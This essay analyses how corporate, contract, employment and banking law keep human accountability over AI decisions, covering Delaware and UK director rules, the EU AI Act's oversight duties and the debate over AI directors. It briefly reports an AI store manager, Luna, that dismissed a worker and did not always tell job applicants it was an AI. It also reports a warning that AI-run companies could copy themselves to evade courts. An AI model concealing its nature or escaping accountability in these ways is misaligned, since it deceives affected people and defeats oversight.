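A company can dismiss an employee who misuses a spending limit, and may be able to sue them. It can switch off a language model, but the model has no money, job or reputation to lose, so somebody else has to answer for what it does. Company law mostly handles this by reserving the highest authority for people. Most of the rules are older than language models, and how they apply isn't always obvious.

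### What Delaware reserves for people

Suppose the appliance company is incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are. Under section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. Every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being, so a model can't be a director.

This still leaves a lot of room for delegation. Boards don't set the price of every product, and nothing in section 141 stops the managers who do from using a model. But the board has to make some decisions itself. It can give many of its powers to a committee, but only directors can sit on the committee, and it can't approve a step that needs a shareholder vote. Most mergers need one, so the full board has to vote on them, even if a model writes the analysis.

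The statute also appears to let a board set something close to a price floor. If all the directors consent in writing, they can approve an action that takes effect if a specified event happens within 60 days. The board could approve the sale of the disused factory site to the first buyer who offers at least $7 million in cash, and have a model look for that buyer. The directors would have made the decision themselves, and could withdraw their consent until the offer arrived.

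### Relying on a model's report

Directors can't check everything themselves, so Delaware's section 141(e) protects those who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also protects reliance on any other person whose expertise the director reasonably trusts and whom the company selected with reasonable care. Delaware has offered such protection for more than six decades, as Uebler (2020) points out, so the drafters were thinking of accountants and bankers.

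A model doesn't count as an outside expert because it isn't a person. Its developer is a legal person, but has given no opinion on bread machines. The directors have a stronger case if the finance director uses a model to prepare a report, checks it and presents it, because the report then comes from an officer. They could also file the model's answer as a company record, but a court might well reject that because it would let a board protect itself with any text it chose to file.

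In every case, the director must rely on the advice in good faith. Suppose a consistency check shows that the model recommends closing the bread-machine line after reading one memo and keeping it after reading another. A director who knows this and still relies on one of the answers will have trouble explaining why.

Directors have a second protection, the business judgement rule, which Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* describes as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. A court won't punish a board for choosing a relaunch over a guaranteed $4 million just because the relaunch failed. It looks mainly at how the directors decided, so using a model could cause them problems. Davison (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reports a South African legal consultancy's warning that directors there may lose this protection if they adopt a model's output as their own decision.

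Boards should at least know when they are relying on a model. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that boards already use AI to summarise papers and challenge management, often without a formal policy.

### What directors must do about a known fault

In the Caremark case of 1996, a Delaware court described two ways directors can fail to oversee a company. They can make no real attempt to set up a system that reports problems to them, or they can set one up and deliberately ignore its reports. In either case shareholders must prove bad faith, which is hard to do.

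The monthly audit of warranty disputes suggested that customers' wording affected whether the model settled. Once the board has seen that result, doing nothing becomes legally riskier for its directors. Many Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but they can't do so for bad faith, and ignoring a known fault is much closer to bad faith than failing to notice one.

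A board that avoids testing the model to protect itself risks the first of the two Caremark failures, which is having no system for reporting serious problems.

The duty has a limited effect on executive decisions. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors over losses on subprime mortgages, and in 2009 a Delaware court distinguished between failing to stop illegal conduct and failing to see a bad business risk. On that reasoning, directors who let an inconsistent model settle lawsuits probably won't be personally liable just because the company lost money. They would be in more danger if the inconsistency led the company to break the law, for instance in how it treats employees. Sensible directors would ask for the results of consistency checks and record what they did about them, but the law may well require less.

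### Independent judgement in Britain

In British law, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only that at least one of a company's directors be a natural person. According to the Act's official notes, the others can be any legal person, including another company. A language model isn't a legal person, so it can't be a director.

The appliance company could try to avoid this by appointing another company as a director and letting a model make that company's decisions. But if the second company is also British, it needs a human director, who owes that company the same duties. Parliament approved a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, though Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors* describes it as not yet in force.

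Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to exercise independent judgement. The law firm RPC explains in *Oscars 2026* (2026) that directors can take advice if they use their own judgement in deciding whether to follow it. The official notes on this section add that directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, but can delegate where the company's constitution allows it.

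A director who signs all of a model's recommendations unread may be breaking the duty to exercise their own judgement, even though the model formally only recommends. If a company's constitution allows the board to delegate, the board could probably lawfully let a model settle warranty disputes of up to $200 without approval, because the directors used their judgement when they set the limit.

### Directors, officers, agents and tools

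| Role | What it involves | Whether a model can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Votes on the board and owes duties to the company | No |
| Officer, such as a chief executive | Runs the business with duties set by the bylaws or the board | Very doubtful |
| Agent, in law | Acts for someone else and can commit them | No |
| Tool | Does what a person or company uses it for | Yes |

The doubt about officers comes from section 142 of the Delaware Code, which lets a company choose its officers' titles and duties and doesn't repeat the natural-person rule. The argument that a Delaware company may therefore appoint a model as chief executive is weak. The same section refers to the "person" who holds an office and to officers who resign, and Delaware's courts hold that officers owe the company duties like those of directors. A model can't owe a duty in any useful sense if nobody can sue it. Steve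 is almost certainly a tool in law, even if Skyfall AI calls it a chief executive.

The word "agent" causes confusion because programmers use it for software that takes actions, while lawyers use it for a person who acts on another's behalf. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

### When a model makes a promise

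A company can't get out of a deal by pointing out that its tool made it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no one reviewed the terms. Suppose the appliance company's sales model agrees to supply 10,000 toasters at $18 each, although the company's private minimum is $20. The company will probably have to deliver them for $20,000 less in total than its minimum. A limit in software could have blocked the deal, but the company can't use a minimum it kept secret to get out of the deal afterwards.

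The best-known case about a chatbot's words is Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision is only modest evidence of what a higher court would do, both because it came from a small-claims tribunal and because it concerned misleading information, not a contract that a bot had negotiated.

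In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled on contracts made by trading programs. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, the programs traded at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court held that the exchange had no right to cancel them. To decide whether the winning side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program.

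That test is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the price. The appliance company might be in a stronger position if a buyer's staff had deliberately tricked its model with a false claim. But the three descriptions of the factory site discussed earlier are all true, and a seller who accepts too little after hearing a true description usually has to honour the deal.

### Dismissing an employee under the EU's AI Act

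The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of AI more strictly than others. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

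The list of high-risk uses includes decisions about hiring, promoting and dismissing staff, but not corporate strategy. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that even in a listed field such as employment, not every AI system counts as high-risk. A model could therefore recommend closing the bread-machine line without triggering these duties, but it would probably trigger them if it then chose which workers to dismiss.

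Luna dismissed an employee at Andon Market in San Francisco, where the Act does not apply, but Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. If Mona recommended a similar dismissal once the Act's duties applied, Andon Labs would have to give the reviewer real power to refuse. The reviewer should also know if somebody prompted the model repeatedly before it reached its answer, as happened with Luna.

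Luna's hiring of staff would raise similar questions. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna offered some applicants work after one phone call of 5 to 15 minutes, and didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, on guaranteed pay, so a worker with a complaint has a company to sue. The Next Web considers the case harder when no person or company is responsible for the agent.

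Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in their accuracy and robustness, but it sets no limit on how much a system's answers may vary when the same question is worded differently.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that EU safety law already covers. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, with some exceptions.

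California's legislature approved a narrower rule in 2026. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers, and would require a person to verify the result when they use such a system to help decide. The bill still needed the governor's signature then, and he had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

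### The duty to test in banks

Banks have come closest to a general duty to test a model before relying on it. From 2011, American regulators expected them to follow guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and a third agency replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected, generally happens before first use. It also recommends that banks have models challenged by independent experts with enough influence to get changes made, and that they consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same assumptions or data.

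The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast, although this advice would be good for a company with nine copies of one language model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. A bank that prices loans with a statistical formula therefore has clearer instructions than one that asks a language model whether to buy a competitor. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that the regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but that failing to replace it is dangerous.

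On 4 November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI under the name "Super Intelligence". Under it, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow, and a bank may classify a system by how much power it has rather than how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

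The framework also accounts for models that may answer the same question differently each time. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. An examiner could ask a bank whether its language model changes its advice when a memo is reworded, but neither document requires the bank to have checked.

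### Whether the law should recognise AI directors

Some legal scholars would give AI a formal role. In a 2024 law review article, Zhaoyi Li suggested that an AI agent could serve effectively as a human-like decision-maker in corporate governance. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, praises the article as foundational.

Giving a model a vote on the board is most attractive for the role of independent director, which is to challenge the managers. A human director may hesitate to oppose the chief executive who arranged the appointment, while a model has no seat or fee to protect. But the chief executive's staff usually write the board papers, and if the model is sensitive to wording, they can influence its vote through phrasing alone.

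Opponents of legal rights for AI models worry about what would happen if a model with those rights caused harm. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that legal personhood for frontier AI would be unjustified and disastrous, and recommends that natural persons keep control. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that an AI-run company could escape accountability by cloning itself. A court could close one copy while another carried on the same business.

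Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an economic version of the objection by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner could split one business into many entities with little capital each. A company with $10 million in assets that does $5 million of harm can pay its victims in full. If its owner had split it into 100 entities with $100,000 each and one of them did the same harm, the victims would get only $100,000. A law requiring each entity to hold $100,000 would not change this, because each already does.

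If all 100 entities ran on the same model, a single defect could make them all cause harm at once, which would make the risk very hard to insure. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentive to prevent harm then matters most, but that the developer bears only a small fraction of the cost under current liability rules.

Supporters could reply that an AI manager should post a bond, a sum set aside to pay for any harm it causes. Delaware already lets companies use bonds to secure their officers' fidelity. Human accountability is also limited, because many directors are insured and exempt from damages for carelessness. A large enough bond would compensate victims better than suing a director with modest savings, and whoever provided it would have a reason to test the model first.

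The bond answers the objection about compensation only if it covers all the entities together and is large enough to pay for the harm from a shared defect. Even then, it doesn't fully replace the effect of a personal sanction. A director who might lose a career has a reason to ask for the consistency results before voting, and to refuse if they are bad. The law could give developers a similar reason by making them pay for more of the harm their models cause, and it should do this before giving the models any legal status.

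This objection would apply even to a model with no wording gap. Steady judgement would make the model a better adviser, but the model would still have nothing to lose. For now, a board can get much of the benefit Li hopes for by using a model to challenge the managers' papers and leaving the votes to people.
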